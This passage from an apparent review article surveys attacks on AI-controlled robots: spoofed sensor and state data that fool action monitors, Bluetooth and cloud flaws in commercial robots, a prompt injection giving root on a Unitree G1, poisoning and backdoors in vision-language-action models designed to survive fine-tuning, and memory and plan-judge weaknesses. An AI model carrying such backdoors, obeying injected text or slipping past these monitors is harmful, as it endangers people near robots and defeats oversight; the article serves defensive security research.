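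The author says this result was to be expected because the model had no independent way to check the readings. The false readings also did not compete with those from a live sensor, as they might on a real robot. All three false readings showed obstacles that did not exist, and none hid a real obstacle, which would be more dangerous.

The LiDAR attacker needs to publish messages on the robot's internal network, for example from a compromised program on the robot, and the test assumed that the operator had left ROS 2's security features off. The author concedes that the same access would let an attacker send movement commands straight to the wheels, but false state is harder to detect. The logs would show an obstacle followed by a sensible response, and a monitor that only checked whether the language model had issued each command would approve that response. The study's text filter inspected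 only the task message, not the LiDAR description.

### What action checks can and cannot catch

Liu and colleagues found that 46 of 61 defence records covered the robot's action interface and eight covered state. A check at the action interface can stop a bad action whatever caused it, but detection depends on the information the check receives.

| Check | Information it needs | What it could miss |
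|---|---|---|
| Limit on speed or step size | The command | Many small movements that add up |
| Limit on joint angles | The command and joint readings | An arm closer to its limit than the readings show |
| Minimum distance from people | A map or sensor data | A person who is not where the data places them |
| Comparison of command and movement | The command and measured movement | A false report that the arm moved correctly |
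| Comparison of image and joint state | Camera images and joint readings | Images and readings altered to agree |

An action limit can work as its developers intended and still permit a collision if it relies on false data. Suppose a rule keeps an arm at least half a metre from people, but a false map places someone a metre farther away than they are. The arm could then reach the person without the software detecting a violation.

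A robot's backup plan may fail for the same reason as its safety check. Gao and colleagues describe a robot that carries a mug towards a restricted area. A check refuses the movement, and the robot can then put the mug down if it finds a suitable surface. A false map that showed the area as open and a table where there was none could defeat both the check and the backup. Gao and colleagues therefore recommend testing safeguards together as well as separately.

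Runtime monitors check for signs of failure as the robot works. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) combines a detector that judges the current scene with a predictor that estimates the risk of a proposed action, which could give a warning before the robot moves. *ActFovea* (2026) checks for other problems, including camera images that arrive late or repeat an old scene. A speed limit would miss a frozen video feed, because the robot could move at a normal speed while acting on an outdated image.

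Warnings also have to arrive in time. If a monitor took half a second to evaluate a scene and the robot replanned every tenth of a second, the robot could carry out five plans before the warning. Faster or stricter monitors may stop the robot needlessly. An accurate alarm has little value if the robot responds by dropping what it is carrying, and *RESCUE* (2026) argues that developers should judge a monitor together with the action its alarm triggers.

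To catch false state data, Liu and colleagues recommend checking whether it is consistent over time and between sensors. If a joint can turn only 2 degrees between readings, a jump of 40 degrees must be an error or a forgery. Smaller false changes would be harder to detect, and a second sensor adds little protection if the same compromised program reports both readings. A force limit built into the motor drive does not use the map, so it could still reduce the harm from a collision the software failed to predict.

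## Wireless links, apps, cloud services and middleware

In the *RIPA* simulation, the attacker could already publish messages on the robot's internal network. Flaws in products on sale show how an attacker might gain that access, usually through links the maker added for set-up, remote viewing or maintenance. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) describes a new database of robot and drone flaws, according to which attackers seldom need to touch the machine.

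### The links around a robot

The owner of a home robot typically sets it up with a phone app, which sends the robot the home's Wi-Fi password over Bluetooth. The robot then connects to the maker's cloud service, which delivers software updates and relays commands from the app when the owner is out. On some robots, a person elsewhere can take over the controls. Inside the robot, middleware carries all of this to the programs that handle perception, planning and movement.

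| Link | Who can reach it | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Bluetooth set-up | Anyone in radio range | Network settings, and movement on some robots |
| Local Wi-Fi | Guests, and any compromised device on the network | Control pages and video, sometimes internal messages |
| Phone app | The account holder, or someone with a stolen login | Tasks, schedules, maps and remote control |
| Vendor cloud | The vendor's staff, and every customer's account and device | Commands and data for the whole fleet |
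| Updates | The vendor, or anyone whose package the robot accepts | All of the software, including safety limits |
| Remote operator | Company staff, the owner, or someone with their login | The robot's whole body, directly |
| Internal messages | Programs on the robot, and devices plugged into it | Sensor readings, plans and motor commands |

A flaw can let an attacker do far more through a link than the link was meant to allow. Bluetooth set-up on Unitree's robots only has to store a network name and password, but flaws in it have twice led to root access.

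A flaw can also let an attacker move from one position to another. GCVE's *CVE-2024-52329* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, reports that plugins in the phone app for ECOVACS home robots did not properly check the server's certificate. An attacker who could intercept the phone's traffic could read or change it and obtain login tokens. They could then act as a remote account holder without going near the robot.

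### Unitree's Bluetooth, radio and cloud links

In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth set-up of Unitree's Go2 and B2 robot dogs and its G1 and H1 humanoids. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), the official record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists all four models and says they share firmware. The robots encrypted their set-up messages, but IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports that the keys were built into the firmware and already public. Anyone in Bluetooth range could therefore gain root access. Makris and Finisterre had contacted Unitree in May and say it stopped replying in July. On 29 September, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes.

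In August 2026, Olivier Laflamme disclosed two more ways to gain root access, both on the G1 EDU. One requires access to the robot's local network. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), it combines an unauthenticated bridge to the robot's internal messages with other weaknesses, including a faulty file upload in the robot's chat feature. The attacker gets in partly through an AI feature but doesn't need to deceive the model.

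The other route starts over Bluetooth, and published reports differ on what the attacker needs. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) describes an attack that requires neither pairing nor credentials. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that the robot accepted the first contact from anyone, but later steps required a key specific to that robot. Unitree's cloud gave this key to any valid Unitree account without checking who owned the robot. According to this report, the attacker had to be both in Bluetooth range and logged in to Unitree's cloud.

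Unitree added the ownership check in July 2026. An attacker now needs an account linked to the target robot or a key they already have, so the change may not help an owner whose key someone collected earlier. Laflamme says Unitree also released firmware on 1 September that reportedly blocks the attack. Laflamme had not checked the fix when Modern Robotics & A.I. covered it on 4 December.

Laflamme says the attack can spread from robot to robot, and tested this with two G1s in one room. The test shows that one robot can infect another, but gives little evidence of how far an infection would spread among robots that are far apart and run different firmware. The cloud fix also breaks the exact sequence that Laflamme used. CraftedSignal's *Unitree G1 EDU Firmware BLE Authentication Bypass and RCE* (2026) indicates that the Bluetooth flaw was not in the catalogue of flaws that attackers are known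 to have used.

The Unitree G1 also has a handheld radio remote, and heise's *39C3* reports that its signal had no encryption and very weak authentication. In a recorded demonstration, researchers from the Chinese security company Darknavy controlled a G1 without physical access or its pairing password. Unitree responded that only the next generation of hardware could fix the flaw, which leaves owners of current robots with no fix to install.

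### Losing control of a Vision 60

Ghost Robotics' Vision 60 is a rugged four-legged robot that armed forces and security teams use. Two official advisories describe six flaws in it.

INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025) reports that the link between the robot and its control tablet had no encryption or authentication, so an attacker could imitate the tablet and take full control of the robot. The robot accepts remote connections over Wi-Fi and 4G, so the attacker might not have to be nearby. The robot's physical ports also accepted any device plugged into them, and the app contained login details for the robot.

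INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026) covers a later version of the app. Anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could watch its cameras, drive it, manage its sensors and use its emergency-stop command without logging in. Someone with a modified app could also join an operator's session unnoticed. A third flaw let an attacker on the local network disconnect the operator and stop them from regaining control.

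This last flaw undermines a common safety plan, which is for an operator to stop a misbehaving robot from the tablet. If the attacker has cut off the tablet, the operator needs either a stop control on a separate link or a switch on the robot. The switch is more secure, but someone has to get close to a moving machine to press it.

INCIBE reported no fix in either advisory and marked all six flaws as not exploited. The advisories list the affected software versions but not the number of robots the researchers tested, so they are stronger evidence about the product's design than about how many robots are at risk.

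### One device's credentials and a whole fleet

A cloud service can turn access to one robot into access to thousands. Each Shark vacuum identified itself to Amazon's cloud with its own digital certificate. A researcher known as tokay0 took a vacuum apart and found that its certificate was valid for messages to and from any Shark device in the same Amazon region, as Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026) explains. Edwin Shuttleworth, a security tester quoted in Rogerson's *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (2026), calls this a failure of authorisation rather than authentication. The cloud could identify which vacuum was connecting, but did not restrict it to its own messages.

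DJI's Romo vacuums had a similar problem. Sammy Azdoufal was building an app to steer a Romo with a game controller. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, DJI's cloud accepted his vacuum's token for many other vacuums. *DJI Romo Robot Vacuum Security Flaw Allowed Remote Camera and Data Access* (Tatar, 2026) reports that about 7,000 vacuums in at least 24 countries responded.

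The Hookii Neomow, a robot lawnmower, had an even weaker design. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues, 2026) found that every mower carried the same cloud login, and that Hookii's message server still had its default administrator password.

| Fleet | What researchers did on particular devices | What they saw across the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Shark vacuums | Controlled a second vacuum that tokay0 had bought | Over 1.5 million serial numbers in 24 hours, about 674,000 with a reply linked to the command feature |
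| DJI Romo vacuums | Steered Azdoufal's own vacuum and followed a journalist's in real time as it cleaned | Responses from about 7,000 vacuums |
| Hookii mowers | Gained root on one mower | 267 mowers connected to the vendor's server |

The Romo case is the best evidence that a flaw reached strangers' homes, because vacuums in those homes sent back data. Although tokay0 did not take control of 674,000 Shark vacuums, many of them were probably vulnerable because the same permissions applied across the region. Some may have lacked a camera or run different software. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say they confirmed that they could send commands to any connected Hookii mower, but they do not describe a test in which they moved someone else's.

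No public evidence shows that criminals used the Shark flaw. The Hookii study found that an outside client had stayed connected to the vendor's server for 49 days and downloaded about 725 MB. The study does not identify the client, which could have belonged to an intruder, a contractor or another researcher.

A company can fix a cloud flaw for every owner at once, but how quickly it does so depends on the company. Tom's Hardware reports that tokay0 told SharkNinja about the problem on 1 March 2026. Rogerson dates the patch to 20 July, more than four months later and only days after tokay0 published the findings. In *Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher* (2026), Vacuum Wars quotes SharkNinja as saying that it had "completely addressed" the flaw. DJI says that it found the Romo problem in an internal review in late January 2026 and released automatic patches on 8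 and 10 February, according to *Security flaw accidentally gave one man control of 7,000 robot vacuums*.

### Finding flaws with an AI agent

The Hookii mower was one of three consumer robots that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues examined with CAI, an AI agent for security testing. Alias Robotics, the security company that develops CAI, led the study. The researchers gave CAI only each product's name. CAI then looked for open interfaces, tested them and built demonstrations of the flaws, while people guided the work and stepped in when a test reached a vendor's cloud. The researchers report 38 flaws across the three robots.

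| Robot | Flaws | Confirmed by a test | Inferred or untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hookii Neomow mower | 9 | Root access without a password | Physical control of other owners' mowers |
| Hypershell X powered exoskeleton | 12 | Bluetooth connection without authentication, and access to other owners' records | An error that might reverse the motors |
| HOBOT S7 Pro window cleaner | 17 | 16 commands without authentication, including motor control | Switching off suction while the robot is on a window |

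The untested entries include the most alarming physical harms. Open Bluetooth access to an exoskeleton worn on the legs is serious, but a later summary by one of the study's co-authors claims more than the study showed. IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026) states that all 177 of the exoskeleton's Bluetooth commands run without authentication from up to 70 metres away. The study counted those commands by analysing the phone app's code, and took the 70-metre figure from a data sheet for the window cleaner's radio.

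IOActive rates 30 of the 38 flaws as critical or high severity. Its researchers assigned the scores themselves and chose not to request entries in the public vulnerability catalogue, so there are no official records to compare those scores with. They tried to contact all three makers, and Hypershell replied that it was not pursuing reports from outside researchers.

In the study, the work took about 7 hours with CAI, compared with an estimated 33 hours for human experts. The researchers say that these times are not controlled measurements. An outside team working without CAI obtained similar results on the exoskeleton in about five hours.

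Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues conclude that anyone with such tools can now do work that once required specialists. Their experiment is limited evidence for this because robot security specialists guided the agent. The Romo case arguably supports the conclusion better, because Azdoufal used an AI coding assistant and found a flaw in thousands of vacuums without looking for one.

AI help of this kind reduces the knowledge an attacker needs, but it does not by itself provide write access. Someone attacking the window cleaner over Bluetooth still has to be within radio range. Flaws in cloud services are more worrying because an attacker who finds one may be able to reach robots anywhere.

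### Taking over the computer or misleading the model

Someone with root on the computer that runs a robot's movement has little need for a jailbreak or an adversarial patch. They can send movement commands directly, replace the camera images, edit the map or turn off the monitor that would raise an alarm. They also avoid much of the uncertainty of attacks on models, because they can send another command if one fails. The patch that Wang and colleagues tested on a real arm worked in about 43% of trials, even with access to all of the model's parameters.

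Root access can also outlast the original flaw. Makris warns that an attacker could hide software in a robot's start-up routine and secretly block new firmware, so the owner might believe that an update had solved the problem.

A robot may have several computers, so a force limit built into a motor drive may still apply after an attacker has taken over the main one. Root access also does not give the robot new skills. According to heise, the Darknavy team spent two weeks working through the G1's protected control software before they could change it. They then made the robot punch a test dummy when it heard a codeword.

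An attacker might still target the model because it may be the only part of the robot they can reach. A visitor to a warehouse with a well-protected network, for example, may be able to speak to a robot or leave a note in front of it but have no way into its software. If the model already controls the robot's skills, an attacker can also ask for an action in ordinary words without learning how the robot's software works.

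An attacker can also take over a robot's computer through its language model. The Darknavy researchers outlined a single-sentence attack of this kind in their abstract for the Chaos Computer Club (CCC). According to heise, the language model could be induced to run system commands with root privileges. The attack worked mainly because the agent's authority was not limited. If the agent had been able to call only a short list of movement functions, the same sentence might have made the robot wave or walk, but could not have given the researchers control of the operating system.

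According to the abstract, a cloud flaw extended this to any Unitree robot connected to the internet. The researchers inferred that reach, and the abstract does not give the number of robots they tested.

A last reason is that different makers may use the same model. A firmware flaw usually affects one company's robots, whereas a phrase that works on a popular model might work on several brands. It is uncertain how often this would happen, because attacks on one VLA have often transferred poorly to another, and each maker gives its model different instructions and skills.

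### People who operate home robots remotely

Remote operation is an input channel with unusually high authority because the robot reproduces the operator's movements. An attacker who takes over the session can control the robot without having to manipulate a model. In the case of 1X's NEO, the attacker would control a robot that, by 1X's specifications, can carry 55 pounds and has two fully jointed hands.

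1X describes NEO as autonomous by default, but it is hard to predict how often the company's remote Experts will need to take over. Fortune (2025) reports that NEO performed none of its tasks autonomously in a test with a Wall Street Journal reporter. According to OODA Loop, 1X has not yet said which functions will work fully on their own.

1X has described safeguards for this channel. The Jerusalem Post reports that owners will use the app to choose when an operator may take over and for which tasks, and that they can block any control they have not approved. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, acknowledged that some risk of a breach would remain.

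These controls protect an owner from an Expert who connects without permission. They also make the owner's app account much more useful to an attacker. If the same login could both approve an Expert's visit and start the owner's remote piloting, someone who stole it would not need to compromise 1X or its staff. 1X's product page does not cover how NEO confirms who is wearing the piloting headset.

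Requiring somebody at home to press a button on the robot before each remote session would stop a thief who had only a password. It would also prevent the owner from starting a session when nobody is home, and 1X promotes NEO partly as a robot that does chores while its owner is out. A second login factor, such as a code from the owner's phone, would be less inconvenient but would not help if the thief had the phone.

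A human operator may also notice things that a model misses. An Expert who saw a note telling NEO to put the silverware outside the front door would probably be suspicious. But an attacker might deceive the Expert in other ways, such as by phoning and pretending to be the owner. The operator also depends on the connection. An attacker who jammed it could not steer NEO, but might leave the robot holding a hot pan until its own software responded.

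### Logins, keys, updates and ROS 2 security

Standard protections would have stopped many of these attacks. A robot or cloud service should authenticate whoever connects (check who they are) and authorise each request (check what they may do). The Vision 60's control page had no authentication. Shark had a form of authentication but gave each vacuum far too much permission.

**Keys for each device.** A shared key makes the security of a whole fleet depend on its least protected robot. Suppose a company has 1,000 robots, and each has an independent 0.1% chance that somebody extracts its key in a given year. The chance that at least one key gets out is:

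1 − (0.999)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

That leak would expose all 1,000 robots if they shared a key, but about one on average if each had its own key with properly limited permissions. Separate keys do not help much if the cloud service sends them to the wrong person, as Unitree's did, or if one robot's key also works on the others, as Shark's did.

**Signed updates.** A maker can sign each update with a private key that never leaves the company, and robots can check the signature before installing the update. Encryption alone does not prove that an update came from the maker. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) reports that attackers could obtain the key material protecting Unitree's updates, so they could alter an update and the robot would still trust it. This appeared to affect every model Unitree was selling in February 2026. According to the record, there was no publicly documented way to get such an update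 onto a robot without the owner's knowledge.

Home robots commonly lack checks on updates. The HOBOT window cleaner accepted unsigned update data, though the researchers sent only harmless test data. CISA's *ECOVACS DEEBOT Vacuum and Base Station (Update A)*, a US government advisory, describes several vacuums that downloaded code without checking its integrity, and lists the software versions that fix this. Even a perfect signature check won't stop malicious code that the maker has signed unknowingly, for example after using a poisoned software package.

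**Isolation.** Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, the founder of Alias Robotics, advises owners of Unitree robots to put them on an isolated Wi-Fi network and turn off Bluetooth. This is easy and sensible, but it works only for links the owner knows about and can control. The Hookii mower's own mobile data connection bypassed the home network, and no documented setting could turn it off. Recorded Future (2026) describes an undocumented remote-access service in Unitree's Go1 robot dog, which an owner would probably not have known to disable.

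**ROS 2 security.** ROS 2 can give each program an identity, encrypt messages and limit which messages each program may send or receive, but developers have to turn these features on and configure them. According to the 2025 advisory on the Vision 60, its ROS 2 system had no authentication by default, so anyone who reached the internal network could read the robot's data.

Turning the features on helps, but researchers have found weaknesses in them. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite a 2022 study that found architectural flaws in SROS2, the standard set of tools for securing ROS 2, and a 2025 study in which attackers stole an autonomous vehicle's stored keys.

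A correctly configured system can still fail if a program has too much permission. An attacker who takes over the camera program can publish false images under that program's valid identity. A bridge between the phone app and the robot's internal messages is riskier because it may need permission to send many kinds of command. On the G1 EDU, that bridge required no login. Encrypting the internal messages would not have stopped an attacker from sending commands that the bridge forwarded.

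## Training data, memory and messages from other robots

A flaw in a wireless link gives an attacker access to a robot that is already working. Other channels carry information that someone wrote before the task began or that another machine supplies. Whoever wrote it may never see the robot, and the effect can last as long as the robot keeps the information.

| Channel | Who can write to it | How long the effect lasts |
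|---|---|---|
| Shared demonstrations (recordings of a robot doing a task) | Anyone whose recordings the developer accepts | Until the developer retrains without them |
| Downloaded model | Its publisher, or someone who swaps the file | Until the developer replaces the model, sometimes despite further training |
| Adapter (a small add-on that changes a model's behaviour) | Whoever trains it or supplies its data | Until the developer removes it, unless it has become part of the model |
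| Software package | Its maintainers, or someone who takes over their account | Until someone removes it and anything it installed |
| Retrieved document | Anyone who can edit a page the robot looks up | As long as the robot keeps finding that version |
| Long-term memory | Users, and bystanders if the robot saves what it sees and hears | Until someone corrects or deletes the entry |
| Message from another robot | That robot, and anyone who controls or imitates it | Often a single decision, or longer if the receiver stores it |

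### Planting a backdoor and setting it off

An attacker may need a supplier's access to plant a backdoor, and a different kind of access to reach the input channel that carries its trigger. Liu and colleagues classify every backdoor as a supply-chain attack because of how it is planted, so their classification does not identify who must be near the robot to trigger it.

*BadVLA* (2025) assumes an attacker who runs the training, such as a company that trains VLAs for customers. The attacker first changes how the model represents any image that contains the trigger, then trains the rest of the model on clean data. The model works normally until the trigger appears, when the rest of the model receives a representation it was not trained on. The robot then goes off course, but the attacker does not choose where it goes.

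*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that aims to make the robot carry out a different task chosen by the attacker. When a particular object is in view, the robot should ignore its instruction, pick up that object and put it on a plate. The attacker needs to poison only 1% of the demonstrations, but also runs the fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data for a particular job.

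The attacker in *State Backdoor* controls only training data, poisoning 10% of the demonstrations without knowing anything about the model the victim will train on them. Someone must later move the arm into the trigger pose. *State Backdoor* suggests a maintenance technician, who has a legitimate reason to reset the joints. The technician would also have to supply the poisoned data or work with someone who did.

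| Backdoor | What the attacker controls beforehand | Trigger | Tasks completed without the trigger | Effect of the trigger | Test on a real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadVLA*, on OpenVLA | The training procedure | A red mug | 97% | Completed tasks fell to 1% | None |
| Huang and colleagues, average of four VLAs | 1% of demonstrations, and the fine-tuning | An extra object | 87% | Robot completed the attacker's task 78% of the time | 80 runs with the trigger |
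| *State Backdoor*, five models | 10% of demonstrations | The arm's starting pose | 79–97% | Task failed 90–98% of the time | All of these results |

The first two rows are simulation results. An unpoisoned OpenVLA still completed 93% to 97% of its tasks with the red mug in view, so the mug was not simply a distraction.

Some backdoors need two triggers at once. Li and colleagues' BackdoorVLA, from *AttackVLA*, activates only when a particular object is in view and the instruction contains a particular phrase. A bystander could bring the object but would need a user's access to add the phrase. Requiring both triggers makes the backdoor less likely to activate by accident during testing, so it is easier to hide but harder to use.

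### Results on real arms

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 for a small six-jointed arm, with 200 ordinary demonstrations and two poisoned ones for each of four tasks. With an extra blue cup on the table, the arm failed its instructed task in 72 of 80 runs. In 46 of the 80, it put the cup on the plate, as the attacker wanted. These 46 runs are better evidence of a backdoor than the 72 failures, because a robot is unlikely to put a cup on a plate by chance. The failures may have had other causes, since the arm failed 40% of its tasks even without the cup and a new object can distract any model.

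Although the share of poisoned data is small, a person who contributed two recordings could not necessarily do the same. In simulation, two older methods given the same 1% got the robot to complete the attacker's task only 13% and 15% of the time. On one group of tasks, the new method reached 86.4% with OpenVLA-OFT. This fell to 68.8% when the team replaced the method's special fine-tuning procedure with a more ordinary one that mixed clean and poisoned data, and to 20.4% when they kept the procedure but used an ordinary, unoptimised object as the trigger. Much of the attack's strength therefore came from designing the object, which a data supplier might be able to do using a public copy of the model.

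*State Backdoor* has the most physical evidence. It tested its attack on five tasks with a low-cost arm, and performance without the trigger stayed within four percentage points of normal. It also tested *BadVLA* on the same arm and reported that this attack worked 54% to 76% of the time, well below its results in simulation. The paper suggests that changes in lighting and viewpoint make visible triggers unreliable.

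The advantage of a pose trigger disappeared in simulation, where lighting and viewpoint matter less. In one simulation result, the trigger appears to have made no difference. The paper counts failed tasks as successes for the attack, and it reports a 45.7% attack success rate on long tasks for a small model called ACT. Without the trigger, ACT completed 48.3% of those tasks and failed 51.7%.

### Trigger words in a planner

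*MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel et al., 2025, accepted at a 2026 robotics conference) describes a backdoor attack on robot planners that use a shared language model on a central server. The backdoor is in a soft prompt, a short series of learned values that adapts the shared model to one robot's job, and the model itself is unchanged. The attacker either supplies the data for tuning the soft prompt or does the tuning. To activate the backdoor, someone must later add a trigger word to the robot's instruction.

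The team tested seven open models, the largest with about 8 billion parameters. With a trigger word, 97.3% to 100% of the attacker's harmful steps appeared in the plans. Without one, plans were free of those steps at least 99.4% of the time. That second figure doesn't measure whether the robot does its job. In a household simulator, average task success was 2 to 7 percentage points higher after the attack, but success on individual tasks changed much more. Llama-2-7B's success rate at working on a computer fell from 96.9% to 61.5%, which an owner might notice without suspecting a backdoor.

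A single soft prompt could hold 20 trigger words, and even the least effective worked 98.1% of the time. With optimised triggers, unrelated words set off the behaviour in 1.6% of cases, compared with 40.3% for hand-picked triggers. The optimised words are often invented, so they would be easier to type than to say to a robot, like the optimised text for VLAs.

The researchers also ran a harmful plan on a real robot arm, using a toy knife and a toy hand. They report no success rate, so the demonstration shows only that it could carry out the plan.

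### Checking each step with a second model

*PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), a defence proposed by an overlapping team, uses a trusted language model to judge a plan before the robot carries it out. It removes irrelevant objects from the description of the room, then checks one action at a time while keeping a record of what has changed. This should help with harm that builds up over several steps, such as when a robot pours detergent into a glass, which may look harmless, and then empties the glass into a coffee maker.

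The researchers tested the judges on household plans into which they had inserted harmful steps, not on plans from a backdoored planner. The results therefore measure how well the judges recognise harm, but not how well they stop MuTRAP. Three of the six judges did worse when checking a plan step by step than when shown the whole plan at once.

| Judge | Harmful plans caught, whole plan (%) | Harmful plans caught, PROTEA (%) | Alarms that were false, whole plan (%) | Alarms that were false, PROTEA (%) |
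|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0 | 92.4 | 9.8 | 19.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5 | 85.6 | 3.7 | 24.6 |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5 | 94.6 | 7.1 | 31.1 |

These judges flagged some harmless steps as threats, such as approaching a bin or turning on a light twice. Harmful plans would be much rarer in a home than in the test set, so an even larger share of a home robot's alarms would be false. PROTEA helped the other three models, which had missed between a fifth and a half of the harmful plans when they were given each plan whole.

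PROTEA suits planners like those in *MuTRAP*, but a backdoored VLA may give it no plan to check.

### Whether fine-tuning removes a backdoor

A developer who downloads a VLA usually fine-tunes it on clean recordings from their own robot. This might erase a backdoor, but *BadVLA* reports that its backdoor survives. Across 12 tests in which the researchers retrained a backdoored model for a different group of tasks, the attack score averaged about 93%.

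Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) got a very different result in *Inject Once Survive Later*. They fine-tuned the same kind of backdoored model on clean data, and its score on OpenVLA was only 31.7%. They argue that *BadVLA* depends on an attacker who can influence the user's fine-tuning. *BadVLA*'s second training stage freezes the part of the model that processes images, which an ordinary user might not do. If *BadVLA*'s retraining test also kept that part frozen, that could explain the difference.

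Zhou and colleagues then designed a backdoor, INFUSE, to survive fine-tuning. They found that fine-tuning changes the vision and language parts of a VLA 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that produce actions, so they put the backdoor in the vision and language parts. Their attacker controls the model before release but has no access to the user's data or training. The table gives attack scores after clean fine-tuning.

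| Model and test | *BadVLA* | INFUSE |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulation | 31.7 | 95.3 |
| π0.5, simulation | 45.2 | 85.9 |
| SpatialVLA, simulation | 39.4 | 91.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, real Franka arm | 36.6 | 79.8 |

Both papers calculate the score by comparing the backdoored model with a normal one:

Score = (1 − S₁ / N₁) × (S₀ / N₀)

S₁ and S₀ are the backdoored model's success rates with and without the trigger, and N₁ and N₀ are the normal model's. On the real arm, the normal model knocked over the right object 45% of the time with the trigger and 46% without it. The INFUSE model did so 8% of the time with the trigger and 44% without it, which gives (1 − 8/45) × (44/46), or about 79%.

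An attack can score high even when it changes little of what the robot does. When the arm had to put an object in a box, INFUSE scored 88.9%, but the robot's success rate fell only from 18% to 2%. Across the three physical tasks, the success rate fell from about 28% to 5%. The simulations give clearer evidence that the attack survives because the robot was good at those tasks to begin with.

Other backdoors weakened without disappearing. In simulation, 5,000 further steps of clean training reduced the success of Huang and colleagues' attack from 86.4% to 73.4%. Performance without the trigger also fell by five points, so part of that drop may reflect a worse model overall. *State Backdoor* found that a version of its trigger used to mark a dataset's ownership survived light fine-tuning but faded as training continued. Fine-tuning is therefore an unreliable way to remove a backdoor, especially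 if the attacker planned for it.

### Public models and makers' own data

The planting step is fairly realistic when a laboratory fine-tunes a public VLA, because the publisher controls every parameter and doesn't need to poison a particular share of anyone's data. As with signed updates, a signature would reveal a swapped file but not a backdoor the publisher planted. A laboratory that pays another company to train its model is in the position *BadVLA* assumes, and has to trust the data and the training procedure.

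If a maker trains a model from scratch on its own data, as Figure did with Helix 2.5, an attacker's main way in is through the recordings. The size of the dataset offers some protection. At the rate Figure reports, its Index collection grows by about 50,400 hours a day, so poisoning 1% of the new material would take 504 hours of bad recordings each day. The experiments above used much smaller datasets, so the share needed at Figure's scale may be much lower, but an occasional contributor would probably still have little influence.

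An employee who can edit the dataset or alter the training code would not face that limit. The maker may also fine-tune its large model for one customer on a small set of recordings, and two poisoned demonstrations per task could again make up 1% of that set.

Remote operators could be another source of poisoned training data if 1X trains NEO on its Experts' sessions. To plant a visible trigger this way, an Expert would have to act out the bad behaviour in somebody's home, and 1X would have to accept the recording.

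A maker that collects robot data may still start from a public vision-language model. The survival tests above began with models that already controlled robots, so they provide little evidence about whether a backdoor in an ordinary vision-language model would survive when the model is converted into a VLA.

### Software packages

An attacker can also supply code. Gong and colleagues distinguish a backdoored model from a malicious program hidden in a package for SROS2, the ROS 2 security tools. An attacker who planted such a package would not need to train a model, and the code could run as soon as the robot started, with whatever permissions the operator had given it.

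The distinction affects repairs because replacing the model would leave the package in place, and reinstalling the software could bring back the same poisoned model. The SROS2 case shows that the route exists, but one case is not enough to estimate how often attackers use it against robots.

### Memory and retrieved documents

A robot's memory can give a brief attack a lasting effect. A visitor might tell a home robot that the owner wants old medicine thrown away. If the robot saved this as the owner's preference, it could act on it weeks later, when the visitor would no longer need access to the robot and nobody would connect the mistake with the visit. The system might also have shortened the conversation to a single note that didn't record who had spoken.

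Documents can work in the same way. Someone who could edit an online manual might add a false step, which a robot would follow whenever it retrieved that page. Al Nahian and colleagues describe an earlier attack that placed a few poisoned examples in the text a planner reads as context, and list it as tested on a real robot. They note that changing or filtering the context can remove this kind of attack, but not a backdoor in a model's parameters. An operator has to find the bad text first, though, and correcting the manual may not correct a summary the robot has already saved.

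Liu and colleagues warn that long-term memory can make a temporary attack persistent, but they count memory among the less-studied channels. The medicine example is therefore a plausible risk, but it has no measured success rate.

### Messages between robots

Robots in a fleet may send one another messages that a corridor is blocked, a job is finished or a shelf has moved. An attacker who controls one robot can send false messages under its valid identity, so encryption and a login would not expose them. An attacker with a stolen cloud credential can also affect a whole fleet, but does not need robots to accept false messages from one another.

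Liu and colleagues recommend that designers assume some robots in a group may send false or conflicting messages. A robot could ask two others to confirm a report before acting on it. That would help if the others had checked it with their own sensors, but not if they had all read the same false map or ran the same backdoored model. Confirmation would also take time, which matters if the report is a warning to stop.

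False messages could spread further if robots stored what they received and passed it on. Liu and colleagues also describe trust between robots as underexplored, so there is little basis for estimating how far false messages would spread. Laflamme's test showed an attack spreading between two physical robots, both Unitree G1s, but it spread as malicious software and did not depend on either robot trusting the other's messages.

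## What attack research assumes and what disclosed flaws show

Researchers have published very few attacks on a robot's memory or on the trust between robots, either because these channels are hard to attack or because few people have tried. Surveys of attack papers and databases of disclosed product flaws might help to settle questions like this, but they give very different impressions of where robots are weak. The papers concentrate on what models see and do, while most of the disclosed flaws are in software that an attacker can reach over a network or from nearby.

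### Three ways to sort the same attack

In an August 2026 survey, Liu and colleagues sort attacks by entry point, dividing a robot system into twelve surfaces that include the supply chain, user instructions, sensors, robot state and the network. To classify an attack, an analyst works through twelve questions in order and stops at the first that fits. The first question is whether someone built the malicious influence into the data or model before deployment, and the second is whether it arrived through the user's own task channel.

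Gong and colleagues, writing in June 2026, assign each of 96 papers to one of four layers, according to where the risk or defence begins. The layers are the foundation model; the robot's own pipeline from sensing to movement; the supporting ecosystem of networks, cloud services and suppliers; and governance, which covers accountability and wider social harm.

*Vision-Language-Action Safety* sorts attacks by timing. Training-time attacks corrupt the model before use, and inference-time attacks act on it while it runs. The survey sorts defences the same way, so a reader can match each threat to the stage when someone could stop it.

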